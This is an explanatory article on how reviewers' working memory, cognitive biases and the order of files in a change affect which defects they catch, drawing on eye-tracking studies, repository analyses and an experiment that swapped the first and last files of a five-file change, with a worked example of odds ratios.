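# Cognitive load, anchoring and the order of attention in code review

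## Code review and the limits of a reviewer's attention

In code review, a developer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the main code. Reviewers look for defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and teams also use review to spread knowledge of the program. Code review grew out of software inspection, a more formal procedure. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, describe the present form as a flexible, asynchronous process in which reviewers use a software tool to examine small, frequent changes in their own time.

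Each reviewer has to work out what an edit does, what its author meant it to do and which other parts of the program it affects, and nobody can hold all of that in mind at once. What a reviewer notices may also depend on things unrelated to the quality of the code, such as the order of the files on the screen or a colleague's earlier comment.

### From submission to approval

Suppose a public library charges 20 cents for each day a book is late, and decides to forgive short delays. A book up to three days late will now cost nothing, but a borrower who is later than that will still pay for every late day. A developer edits the library's program and submits a change, which is a set of edits to one or more files that is reviewed before it enters the main code. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, a change is called a "pull request". The author writes a description, someone selects a suitable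 reviewer, and the tool notifies that person.

The reviewer first sees the title and description, which should quickly convey the goals and scope of the change, according to *Reviewing Pull Requests*, The Carpentries' guide for maintainers of shared projects. The description may link to the discussion in which the library's staff asked for the new rule. The reviewer then sees the list of files, which GitHub and most other popular tools sort alphabetically, according to *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022). Whether that default causes reviewers to miss defects is a question for experiment. Here the list has three files, and the test file comes last only because "test" follows "main" in the alphabet.

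Under each file name the tool displays a diff, a view of the change that marks deleted lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. The first two files look like this:

```
src/main/FeeCalculator.java
    int fee(int daysLate) {
+       if (daysLate < 3) return 0;
        return daysLate * 20;
    }

src/main/NoticeMailer.java
-   text = "Your book is late.";
+   text = "Your book is late. You owe $" + calculator.fee(daysLate);
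```

A colleague has already commented on the wording of the notice, and every later reviewer can read the comment. The tool also shows the results of automated tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. The author's tests check that a book two days late costs nothing and that a book five days late costs 100 cents, and both pass.

However, the change has two defects. A book exactly three days late should be free, but `<` excludes three, so the borrower pays 60 cents. The calculator also returns the fee in cents, while the notice prints it with a dollar sign, so a borrower who owes $1 gets a notice for $100. Neither test covers either defect.

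GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to go through a change one file at a time. Reviewers can comment on any line and mark a finished file as "Viewed", which collapses it and advances a progress bar. The comments stay private until the reviewer submits them with a summary and one of three verdicts: comment, approve or request changes.

Say that the library's reviewer spots the wrong sign, comments on it and requests changes. The author corrects the line. Because the calculator file has changed, GitHub removes its "Viewed" mark and the file unfolds again; the notice file has not changed and stays folded. The reviewer checks the corrected line and approves, and the hundred-dollar notice goes into the main code. (The author could also have been a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits changes. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, responds to review comments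 by adding further edits.)

The record of this review consists of one comment and two verdicts. Nobody can tell from it whether the reviewer read the notice file carefully, skimmed it or collapsed it without reading it.

### Memory, load and fading attention

*The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) defines working memory as the ability to keep a small amount of information readily accessible for a short time. The library's reviewer needed working memory to find the second defect, because the dollar sign in the notice looks wrong only to someone who still remembers that the fee is in cents. Researchers call this kind of defect delocalized, because a reader can recognize it only by combining code from separate places.

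Coblenz (2021) reports in *Toward a Theory of Programming Language and Reasoning Assistant Design* that estimates of working memory capacity range from about four to seven items. Even a short function has more parts than that. Programmers manage because they can recall familiar facts from long-term memory, combine several details into one unit, and write things down, though they then have to look up what they wrote. A reviewer who has worked on the fee calculator for years doesn't have to hold "cents" in mind as a new fact.

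Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory. The term comes from a theory that the psychologist John Sweller developed to explain why some lessons are hard to learn. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) sets out the theory's current form, in which load depends on how many elements a person must process together to understand any of them. Memorizing chemical symbols is a long task but a light load, because each symbol can be learned on its own. Solving 3x = 9 involves far less material, but a beginner must relate all of it at once. The same is true of code review. A change that renames one variable in forty places is long and tedious to review, but the library's two-line mismatch between cents and dollars may well demand more of working memory.

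The theory separates intrinsic load, which comes from the material, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. To judge the new fee rule, a reviewer has to relate the three-day limit, the comparison sign and the daily charge, and this load is intrinsic because it remains however the tool displays them. If the tool put twenty unrelated files between the calculator and the notice, the reviewer would also have to search for the connection, which would add extraneous load. The two add up, so better presentation should help most where the material is already demanding and make little difference to an easy change. This prediction needs testing in code review, because the theory's evidence comes mainly from teaching. Chen and colleagues also insist that load depends on the person, so no count of lines or files can give the load of a change for every reader.

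Attention decrement is the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence, and so to remember them less well. For example, a reviewer might study the calculator line by line and then only glance at the test file at the bottom. Fregnan and colleagues consider both attention decrement and exhausted working memory as reasons why later files might be reviewed less well. Either would lead reviewers to miss more defects towards the end of a list, so a count of missed defects can't by itself show which was the cause.

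### Biases in judgment

Load and fading attention limit how much a reviewer can take in, while cognitive biases skew the reviewer's judgment in a particular direction. Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, define these biases as systematic deviations from optimal reasoning and note that the same bias sometimes has different names in different articles. Four terms matter for review, and they overlap enough that it helps to define them.

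Anchoring is staying too close to the first information received when forming a judgment. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, introduced the term for numerical estimates, where people start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little. In code review, a second reviewer who reads a colleague's "low risk, two-minute job" may find a billing error and still rate the change as only slightly risky. Tversky and Kahneman drew their starting numbers from a wheel of fortune in front of the participants, so the numbers held no information about the answer. A colleague's opinion usually does hold some, so staying near it is an error only when the reviewer gives it more weight than it deserves.

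Tversky and Kahneman describe availability bias as judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Recent and much-discussed failures are easy to recall regardless of how often they occur, so a reviewer who spent last week fixing a time-zone failure may check every date in the library's change and never think about currency.

Priming means that an earlier stimulus makes related things come to mind more easily. After reading a comment about the `<` sign, for instance, a reviewer may start to notice other comparison signs. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, connect priming with availability bias: a visible comment could bring one kind of defect to mind and steer the next reviewer's attention. This might also make the reviewer overlook other kinds of defect, but that doesn't follow from the definition of priming.

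Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that fit one's existing beliefs. A reviewer who takes the passing tests as proof that the fee rule works might try a book five days late, get the right answer, and never try one three days late. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case, in which a reviewer under time pressure tries to validate the code instead of analyzing it objectively. They assumed this behavior as a basis for designing a tool and did not measure it.

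### Two kinds of evidence

To learn how any of these influences affects review, researchers need to know what a reviewer missed, but in ordinary work nobody has a complete list of the defects in a change. Experimenters therefore put errors into the code on purpose, called seeded defects. They can then calculate review effectiveness, the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds, and efficiency, the number found per unit of time. If the two library defects had been seeded, the reviewer who found one of them in ten minutes would have an effectiveness of 50 percent and an efficiency of six defects per hour.

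Experimenters randomly assign participants to groups that differ in one respect, such as the order of the files or the presence of an earlier comment. With enough participants, random assignment evens out differences in skill and experience, so the experimenters can attribute a clear gap between the groups to the one difference they introduced. Participants must not guess the purpose, so Fregnan and colleagues asked people to review as they normally would and did not mention that the code contained defects. Experimenters also need a rule for deciding whether a reviewer found a defect. In that study, a remark counted if it was close to the defect and clearly described it; one researcher classified the remarks and a second checked the result. A reviewer who noticed the problem but wrote nothing counts as having missed it. Some experiments also use eye-tracking to record where on the screen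 participants look.

This control makes the experiments less realistic. Experimenters tend to use short, self-contained, unfamiliar code, since a long task drives volunteers away. Participants have no colleague waiting for an answer and will never have to maintain the program. Most experiments also seed only a few defects, and a result for a wrong comparison sign may not apply to a security hole.

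Repository studies collect thousands of real changes from a site such as GitHub, count the comments on each file, and look for patterns by position, size or type of file. Their strength is that the reviewers were doing their jobs and did not know that anyone would study them. But a comment doesn't prove that anyone caught a defect, since it may be a question, a compliment or a complaint about spacing. A reviewer may also have read a file closely and left no comments because they found nothing wrong.

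Comment counts can also mislead. A reviewer who sees the same mistake in five files may comment on the first and ask the author to correct the rest, which leaves the later files with fewer comments even though the reviewer's attention didn't decline. The order of the files isn't random either. Test files tend to sort towards the end and may attract fewer comments for reasons unrelated to their position. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have recorded, such as file type and the number of changed lines. A pattern in comments is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, and if the results agree, they are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

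### Reading an odds ratio

Many review experiments report their main result as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Take an invented experiment with two groups of 100 reviewers and one seeded defect:

| Group | Found it | Missed it | Probability of finding it | Odds of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 60/40 = 1.50 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

The probability of finding the defect is the number of reviewers who found it divided by the number in the group, while the odds are the number who found it divided by the number who missed it. The probability was 0.60 in group A and 0.40 in group B, a ratio of 1.5. The odds were 1.50 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25. Reviewers in group A were thus one and a half times as likely to find the defect, and calling them "more than twice as likely" would mistake odds for probability. Similarly, group B's odds were 56 percent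 lower than group A's, but its probability was only 33 percent lower.

Researchers use odds because of logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It expresses the logarithm of the odds as a sum of contributions from several factors, so that researchers can estimate the effect of file order, say, while holding experience constant:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

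Here p is the probability of finding the defect, each x is a factor, and each b is that factor's estimated contribution. Raising e to the power b gives the factor's odds ratio, so a b of 0.81 corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.25.

For rare events, the odds ratio and the probability ratio are nearly equal. If two reviewers in 100 find a defect in one group and one in 100 in the other, the odds ratio is 2.02 and the probability ratio is 2. The ratios differ widely when about half the participants find the defect. Practical importance is hard to judge from an odds ratio without the underlying rates. Success rates of 90 and 80 percent also give an odds ratio of exactly 2.25, although the better group is only one-eighth more likely to succeed.

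## Where reviewers look: eye-tracking evidence

An eye tracker shines infrared light at a person's eyes, films the reflections and calculates which point on the screen the person is looking at. In the library's review, it could at least have shown where the reviewer looked, since the record can't show whether the reviewer read the notice file or only collapsed it.

### From eye movements to data

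When people read, their eyes alternate between pauses and jumps. *A practical guide on conducting eye tracking studies in software engineering* (Sharafi, Sharif and colleagues, 2020) calls the pauses fixations and gives their usual length as 100 to 300 milliseconds. Readers take in most information during fixations. They see little during the jumps, called saccades, which last 40 to 50 milliseconds. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as a function or a single line, and add up the fixations in each. The order in which the eyes visit these areas is the gaze path.

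In the library's change, the line that returns the fee might be one area of interest and the line that prints it in the notice another. A reviewer whose eyes move from the notice to the calculator and back was probably checking one against the other. A gaze path without that jump is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who remembers that the fee is in cents doesn't need to look again.

Researchers usually treat total fixation time as a measure of how much attention a piece of code received. They also use the length of saccades. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) treats short saccades as a sign of close, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming. Both interpretations depend on people thinking about what they are looking at.

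Even if that assumption holds, a long fixation is ambiguous. Sharafi and colleagues note that a cluster of fixations may mean interest or difficulty. A reviewer who stares at `daysLate < 3` may be testing it carefully against the new rule, or may be confused about what the rule was. Checking whether the reviewer found the defect does not settle the question. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but people naturally keep looking at a bug they have just spotted, so the discovery may have caused the long look.

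The absence of a fixation on a line is also weak evidence that the reviewer did not see it. Eye trackers record only the small central region of sharp vision, and the reviewer may have seen the line at the edge of view. Common trackers are accurate to between half a degree and one degree, according to Sharafi and colleagues. At 50 centimeters from the screen, an error of one degree is almost 9 millimeters, enough to assign a glance to the wrong line of code.

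### The first scan

The best-known result about gaze in code review comes from a study of five graduate students, *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006). Each student reviewed six C programs of 12 to 23 lines, knowing that every program contained one seeded logical defect. One program, for example, should have added the integers from 1 to n but stopped before n, an error much like the library's misplaced `<`. A review ended when the student found the defect or after five minutes. The researchers discarded three of the 30 recordings because the tracking data were poor.

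The students tended to read the whole program briefly from top to bottom and then concentrate on particular parts. In the first 30 percent of the review time, they looked at 72.8 percent of the lines. Uwano and colleagues called this first pass the scan and measured it as the time a student took to read 80 percent of the non-blank lines. When the scan took less than 0.8 of the average scan time, students needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the defect. After longer scans, they found it faster than average. The researchers attribute this to careful readers noticing several suspicious lines in the first pass, while hurried readers miss some of them and get stuck on code that is fine.

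That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The students chose how long to scan, so the same skill or familiarity with the program could have produced both the steady first pass and the quick discovery. The recordings also came from only five people, so one unusually fast or slow student could account for several of them. And if a student stops halfway down to study a suspicious loop, that time still counts toward the first scan, so a "long scan" may already include part of the detailed search.

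Other researchers have also seen reviewers begin with an overview of the code. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012, and *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++* (Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues, 2024) lists theirs among several studies with this result. Hauser and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 34 people reviewing eight short C++ programs, six of which contained errors. They classed the 16 participants with at least five years of programming experience as experts and the other 18 as novices, and divided each recording into three equal parts.

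The experts' behavior is consistent with a scan followed by a focused search. Their median time on the faulty lines was 3.0 seconds in the first third of the recording, 10.2 seconds in the second and 4.0 seconds in the last. The novices showed no significant change. People with more programming experience were more likely to find the errors.

But some of the study's other figures are hard to accept. Saccades connect fixations, so a recording should contain about as many saccades as fixations. In the last third, Hauser and colleagues report a median of about 1,340 saccades and only 166 fixations. They take the rising number of saccades as a sign that reviewers had moved on to detailed reading, and that part of their argument seems unreliable.

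It's also unclear how far the scan applies to ordinary changes. A reviewer can look over a 20-line program before deciding where to concentrate. Reading 80 percent of a 2,000-line change would be most of the job, so a reviewer who wants an overview would have to get it from the description and the list of files.

### Jumping around the code

After the scan, reviewers often look back. For about half of all variables, the students in the 2006 experiment returned to the declaration soon after they first saw the variable in use. They also went back to lines that had recently used the same variable. When one student reached the line that printed an average, his eyes went to the line that calculated it, then to the loop that produced the sum and the count. Uwano and colleagues suggest that reviewers do this to recall and recalculate a value. If so, looking back would compensate for limited working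 memory, though they found no significant relation between these eye movements and success in finding defects.

Experienced programmers seem to jump around in code more than novices do. In *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?*, Peitek, Siegmund and Apel summarize earlier studies in which novices read code much like ordinary text, while experts tended to follow the order in which the program runs. Participants in those studies were trying to understand code, not review it. For review, Hauser and colleagues cite Begel and Vrzakova (2018), who linked recurring patterns of eye movement to different reviewing strategies. Hauser and colleagues also cite that work as evidence that more competent reviewers jump around more. This complicates using long saccades as a sign of skimming, since an expert who follows a call to a distant function makes them too.

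Several often-cited findings about which parts of a function programmers read come from people who were writing summaries. In *Factors Influencing Dwell Time During Source Code Reading*, Peterson, Abid and colleagues (2019) asked five experts and thirteen novices to summarize methods (Java's term for functions) from large open-source projects. Another study of the same task, *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019), compared how often programmers returned to a method's body with how often they returned to its signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. The longer the method, the more the experts favored the body. Reviewers may well do the same, but their task is different. Someone summarizing the library's calculator could write "charges a daily fee after a short grace period" without noticing whether the sign was `<` or `<=`, but a reviewer needs to notice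 because that sign is the defect.

Fixation counts from different studies aren't directly comparable either. The 2006 experiment counted any pause of more than 50 milliseconds, the study of Java summaries required more than 100, and Khojah and colleagues required more than 200. A brief pause on a line could therefore count as a fixation in the first study but not in the last.

### Measuring a reviewer's load

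If researchers could measure cognitive load during a review, they could test whether a given way of presenting a change makes the work easier. One possible measure is gaze. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 37 students reviewing six patches to a Java charting program and treated the number and length of fixations as signs of load. The students spent significantly more visual effort on patches labeled "high priority". But the label doesn't make the code harder to understand, so the students may have been taking more care, which this measure can't distinguish from higher load.

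One paragraph in the study's methods section also describes a different experiment, in which participants fixed two bugs with help from a colleague or GitHub Copilot. The rest of the paper consistently describes code review, but an error this large is a reason to treat the paper's details with caution.

Pupil size is another possible measure, because pupils tend to widen with mental effort. They also widen in dim light, so an experimenter has to keep the lighting constant, which is easier in a laboratory than in an office. According to *GazePrinter* (2026), a paper about showing novices where experts look in unfamiliar code, Hijazi and colleagues built a prototype called iReview that predicts the quality of a review from the reviewer's gaze and heart rate variability, the small differences in time between heartbeats. A tool could use such predictions to decide when to request a second reviewer.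 But a team couldn't tell from them whether the first reviewer had been overloaded, bored or worried about something else, and each of those calls for a different remedy.

According to Sharafi and colleagues, a handful of studies of software work have combined eye tracking with brain imaging to measure cognitive load or task difficulty. Huang and colleagues used this combination to study bias in code review. Their study found that reviewers behaved differently depending on who they thought had written the code, according to Yabesi and colleagues. None of these methods can yet show that a reviewer's working memory is full.

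### Tools that respond to gaze

In *Towards Modeling and Improving Human-Centered Code Review*, a thesis from Lund University, Gullstrand Heander (2025) argues that review tools have changed little since 1990, when the first dedicated tool already offered a side-by-side diff and comments. Gullstrand Heander also helped develop Gander, a platform published in 2023 for trying out help that depends on where the reviewer is looking. According to its page, *Gazing at Code Review*, the project aims to study how such help could adapt to a developer's needs during a review. *GazePrinter* reports that Gander can trace a reviewer's gaze and replay it afterwards.

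Replays of reviewers' eye movements may be useful. After the 2006 experiment, Uwano and colleagues asked the students what they had been thinking. With only the code in front of them, most gave general answers, such as having read the main function first. When they watched a replay of their own eye movements, they could explain why they had passed over particular lines. One had assumed that a piece of code was correct "because it is written in a typical way". That assumption would not appear in a comment thread, but a team that had missed a defect would want to know about it.

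*GAZEAIDE* (2026) describes a tool that can tint the lines a person has already looked at, fade them, or turn the viewed regions into the steps of a guided review. This would be more precise than GitHub's "Viewed" box, which a reviewer can tick without reading anything. The paper offers these features as possible applications and does not show that they improve review. They could even do harm, since a reviewer who had looked at the dollar sign without noticing the problem might take the tinted line as checked.

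### Several files

Almost all of this evidence comes from code that fits in one file, and often on one screen. One reason is that a tracker records only a position on the screen, and scrolling or switching files makes it harder for software to work out which line was there at that moment. Hauser and colleagues kept their programs to 50 lines to avoid scrolling. An experimenter also has to supervise each session, which keeps samples small and tasks short. Other researchers leave out connections between files to isolate the effect they are studying. Khojah and colleagues, who found that 32 practitioners looked longer at code with a machine-written label, used four single-file changes and removed lines that depended on other files.

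*DRESREM 2*, an early study by Uwano, Monden and Matsumoto, followed reviewers across several documents. The researchers seeded nine defects in a 30-line design document for a rental-house search system. Eleven participants, nearly all students, provided usable data. They could compare the design with the requirements, a data file and a checklist, and they switched documents every 19.9 seconds on average, or about 75 times in a typical 25-minute review. If reviewers switch between source files anywhere near this often, the distance between related files in a list could matter a good deal.

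Participants who spent more of their time on the requirements tended to find more of the requirements that the design had left out. *DRESREM 2* calls this correlation significant (r = 0.593, p = 0.054), although the p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With eleven people, the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a very strong one.

Newer software has removed much of the technical obstacle. The students in *An Eye for Trust* could scroll, edit, run tests and open any file in a program of about 300,000 lines while the tracker recorded which code they were looking at. But each of the six patches altered a single class, so the students never had to work through a long list of changed files. In *Human Attention During Localization* (2025), programmers searched for memory bugs in large C programs for up to two hours each, so long recordings are feasible, but the programmers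 were working from bug reports, not reviewing a change. Fregnan and colleagues varied a file's place in the list of changed files, but they measured how long each file stayed on the screen, and a file can stay on the screen while the reviewer looks elsewhere.

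## Files shown later in the list

The fee calculator comes first in the library's change only because F precedes N. If its author had called it `OverdueFee.java`, reviewers would have seen it after the notice. Fregnan and colleagues asked whether a file's position affects how it is reviewed. They first looked for a link between position and comments on real changes, then ran an experiment that swapped the first and last files.

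### Whether reviewers follow the list

The position of a file can matter only if reviewers roughly follow the order shown, and many do. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2017), in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, logged 292 review sessions at a company with about 20 developers. Reviewers started with the first file in 53 percent of the sessions, and 37 percent of their moves between files took them to the next one in the list. Half of these reviews covered twelve files or more, so both percentages would have been far lower if reviewers had picked files at random. In the researchers' survey, 73 percent of 132 respondents said they start with the first file often or always.

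Many reviewers don't follow the list, though. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, examined 23,241 pull requests from Java and Python projects. In 44.6 percent of them, the reviewer's comments didn't follow alphabetical order. Comments are an imperfect record of reading order, since a reviewer may read everything before writing anything. Still, the last file in the list must often differ from the last file read. Comparisons by list position therefore mix reviewers who followed the list with reviewers who didn't, which probably makes the effect of reading a file late look smaller than it is.

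### Comments by position

Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 of them, about one in eight, had received a review comment from a human. The researchers excluded pull requests with a single file, which have no file order, and those with more than ten files. In the rest, the first files had the most comments, and the number fell towards the end of the list. Bacchelli (2022), a co-author, showed in a talk that the same decline appears in pull requests with two, seven and ten files.

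The researchers measured the pattern with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together. The correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203, so knowing the position would help only a little in guessing how many comments the file received. Because code authors add and edit files in response to comments, the researchers repeated the calculation with only the first version of each change and the comments on it. The correlation was then −0.152.

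The researchers counted only the first comment in each discussion, so that a long argument about one file wouldn't inflate its total. One of them also read 100 randomly chosen pull requests, looking for comments that asked the author to fix the same problem elsewhere. Eight of the pull requests had such a comment, which is probably too few to explain the whole decline in comments on later files.

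Most files receive no comments, and ordinary regression handles such data badly, so the researchers used a hurdle model. Its first step is a logistic regression that estimates whether a file gets any comments. The second step estimates how many comments a file gets, using only files with at least one. Both steps adjusted for the number of lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. For this model, the researchers used only Java files in changes with at least three files. They expressed each file's position as a fraction of the list's length, so the last file counts as 1 however long the list is.

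A later position was associated with fewer comments in both steps. In the first step, the coefficient for position was −0.343. Position in a five-file change runs from 0.2 to 1, so if the first and last files are alike in everything else the model includes, the estimated odds of getting a comment are e^(−0.343 × 0.8), or 0.76, times as high for the last file, which is 24 percent lower. With only the first version of each change, the estimated odds are 16 percent lower.

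The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* fits a different model to the same data and reports a steeper decline. Each successive file gets about 16 percent fewer comments, so the fifth would get about half as many as the first. The model explains 36 percent of the variation, and the blog's author treats it as a rough guide. The two analyses don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference between their results suggests that the size of the decline depends a good deal on the choice of model.

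### The same pattern in a commercial project

Reviewers of open-source projects are often volunteers, and employees might be more thorough. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) checked this at JetBrains in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*. From 51,566 reviews of the company's programming environment, IntelliJ IDEA, between January 2020 and February 2023, they analyzed the 9,475 in which the change had several files and at least one file had received a comment. The rank correlation between position and comments was −0.121, in the same direction as in the open-source projects but smaller.

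Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Bagirov and colleagues divided each file's position by the number of files in its change, and its number of comments by the total for the change. Without this step, change size alone can create a correlation between position and comments, because only fairly large changes have a ninth file, and reviewers comment on a smaller share of the files in those changes. Fregnan and colleagues describe a similar adjustment for their hurdle model but not for their correlation.

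Bagirov and colleagues also compared the alphabetical list with a random shuffle. For each review, they scored the highest-placed file with a comment 1 if it was first in the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The alphabetical order averaged 0.537, while shuffled lists would have averaged 0.491. Files with comments were therefore slightly nearer the top than expected by chance.

The researchers conclude that reviewers favor files near the top. This assumes that a file's alphabetical position is unrelated to whether it has problems. But they had no independent measure of problems, and counted a file as problematic if it had received a comment. If files near the start of the alphabet give reviewers more to comment on, they would receive more comments even without any bias.

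### When the alphabet isn't arbitrary

Bacchelli calls the names of Java packages, the folders programmers sort their code into, "kind of random". He makes an exception for test files, which the hurdle model adjusts for, but there are probably other exceptions.

Review tools sort files by their full path, so folder names count before file names. A folder called `api`, which often defines how other programs may use the code, comes before one called `impl`, and `core` comes before `util`. Java programmers also tend to put "Abstract" or "Base" at the start of the names of classes that others build on, which places them near the top of their folder. If reviewers have more to say about such files than about a small helper in `util`, files that come early in alphabetical order will get more comments even when the tool displays them in a different order. Neither Fregnan and colleagues nor Bagirov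 and colleagues measured how important each file was.

Alphabetical order can also put important files late in the list. One of the 1,355 developers surveyed by Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) in *Breaking the Alphabet* complained that the main file of a change may be halfway down the list, "buried under config or test directories". In a project organized like that, the pattern in the comments would understate the effect of position. Since the pattern could overstate or understate the effect, depending on the project, the experiment is the main evidence that the effect is real.

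### Swapping the first and last files

Fregnan and colleagues wrote a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and seeded defects in two of them. They chose five because they expected that fewer files would weaken the effect and more files would lead more participants to give up.

The first defect, called the corner case, closely resembles the library's wrong comparison sign. According to a shop's documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10 percent discount, but the code checks for a level greater than 2, so customers at level 2 don't get it. The second defect is in code that calculates shipping costs by country. In a Java `switch` statement, the program runs the instructions for the matching case and continues into the next case unless it reaches a `break`. The case for the United Kingdom has no `break`, so the program multiplies the cost by 1.27 and then doubles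 it.

One group of participants saw the corner case in the first file and the missing break in the last, and the other group saw them in the reverse order. The researchers renamed the files to produce each order while keeping both lists alphabetical, as participants would expect. The two defective files were unrelated and almost the same length. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 completed it and either left a remark or spent at least ten minutes on the review. Of these, 56 had been randomly assigned to one group and 50 to the other, and the groups had similar experience.

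| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 | 0.346 |

The file's importance can't explain the result for the corner case, because the same file appeared in both places, and random assignment makes differences in skill an unlikely cause. The size of the effect is much less certain, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from these counts, of 6 to 43 percentage points. The results also exclude people who gave up partway, who may include those whose attention faded most.

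The difference for the missing break was not statistically significant. In his talk, Bacchelli said that participants were equally likely to find this defect wherever it was, but there is too little data to show that. The confidence interval runs from 10 points in favor of the last file to 28 points in favor of the first, so a sizable effect is still possible.

It's also unclear whether position affects the two defects differently. If it affected both equally, chance would still produce a gap this large between the two odds ratios about one time in four. To explain the gap, Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner case takes more effort because the reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation, while a missing `break` is a familiar pattern that someone can spot without understanding the code. Their participants' remarks fit this explanation. One who missed the corner case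 hadn't read the documentation carefully enough, and one who found the missing `break` said they look for `break` in every `switch`.

Every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last, so each person's two results can also be compared. Twenty-six participants found both defects and 30 found neither. Of the 50 who found exactly one, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. The ratio was about two to one in both groups, whichever defect came first. This makes a general effect of position more plausible than the separate results do.

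The Shape of Code's reanalysis of the experiment estimates that a defect's being in the first file helped reviewers find it about as much as three extra years of Java experience. But the same model explains almost none of the variation in which reviewers found which defects. Moving a file would therefore change the overall results of a large group of reviewers, but knowing its position would help little in predicting whether a particular reviewer finds a particular defect.

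### Sixty-four percent of what

People usually cite this experiment's result as "64 percent" and often attach that number to the wrong quantity. It is the reduction in the odds of finding the corner-case defect when it was in the last file instead of the first. With the defect in the first file, 34 participants found it and 22 didn't, so the odds were 1.55. With it in the last file, 18 found it and 32 didn't, so the odds were 0.56, which is 0.36 times as high. When the researchers adjusted for experience, interruptions and time spent, the reduction was 62 percent.

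The probability of finding the defect fell from 61 percent when it was in the first file to 36 percent when it was in the last, a relative drop of 41 percent.

In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman and colleagues write that developers were 64 percent less likely to detect defects in the last file, but elsewhere in the paper they write that bugs in the first file were 64 percent more likely to be detected. They repeat the second claim in *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a study of whether files further down the list need more bug fixes later. Both claims are wrong. The first treats odds as probability and so overstates the drop by half. The second makes the same mistake and also reverses the comparison, and it is close to the correct figure of 69 percent only by coincidence. Both also refer to bugs in general, although the number comes from one defect.

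Bacchelli made a larger error in his talk when he said that the group who saw the corner case first was "175 percent more likely" to find it. He had treated the odds ratio of 2.75 as a ratio of probabilities. The defect was found by 61 percent of participants when it was in the first file and 36 percent when it was in the last, whereas an increase of 175 percent would have meant that 99 percent found it in the first.

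### What participants noticed

The first file was on participants' screens for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09, and the difference was significant in both groups. Participants could have missed a defect in the last file simply because they spent less time on it. However, the first file is on the screen when the page opens, and some participants may have left it there while they worked out what the change was for.

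After the review, the researchers showed participants both defects and asked whether position had influenced their success in finding them. 72.6 percent said no for the corner case, and 76.4 percent said no for the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between these answers and the results, and conclude that developers are unaware of the effect.

The measured effect doesn't necessarily contradict what participants said about position. The share who found the corner case was 25 percentage points lower when it came last. If a late position never helped anyone, it changed the outcome for about one participant in four. The other three would have had the same result in either position, so they were right to say that position made no difference to them. Participants couldn't know which group they were in, because each saw the files in only one order.

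Only about 8 percent of the developers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed said that the order of files had ever affected their ability to find bugs. The paper's summary figure of 63.9 percent combines developers who were concerned about missing bugs because of file order with those who were uncertain, and most of that group had answered "maybe".

### Why the last file might suffer

A third possible cause, besides fading attention and overloaded working memory, is that reviewers stop early, and they may do so because they have already found something. For more than 50 years, radiologists have studied why someone who finds one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss a second. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research. The original explanation was that radiologists are satisfied with the first finding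 and stop looking, but the evidence for it was mixed. In one experiment, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped early.

A newer study supports the original explanation. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked radiologists and members of the public to look for faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. When a picture contained an easy face and a hard one, people found the hard face less often than when it appeared alone. The drop was largest among people who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face.

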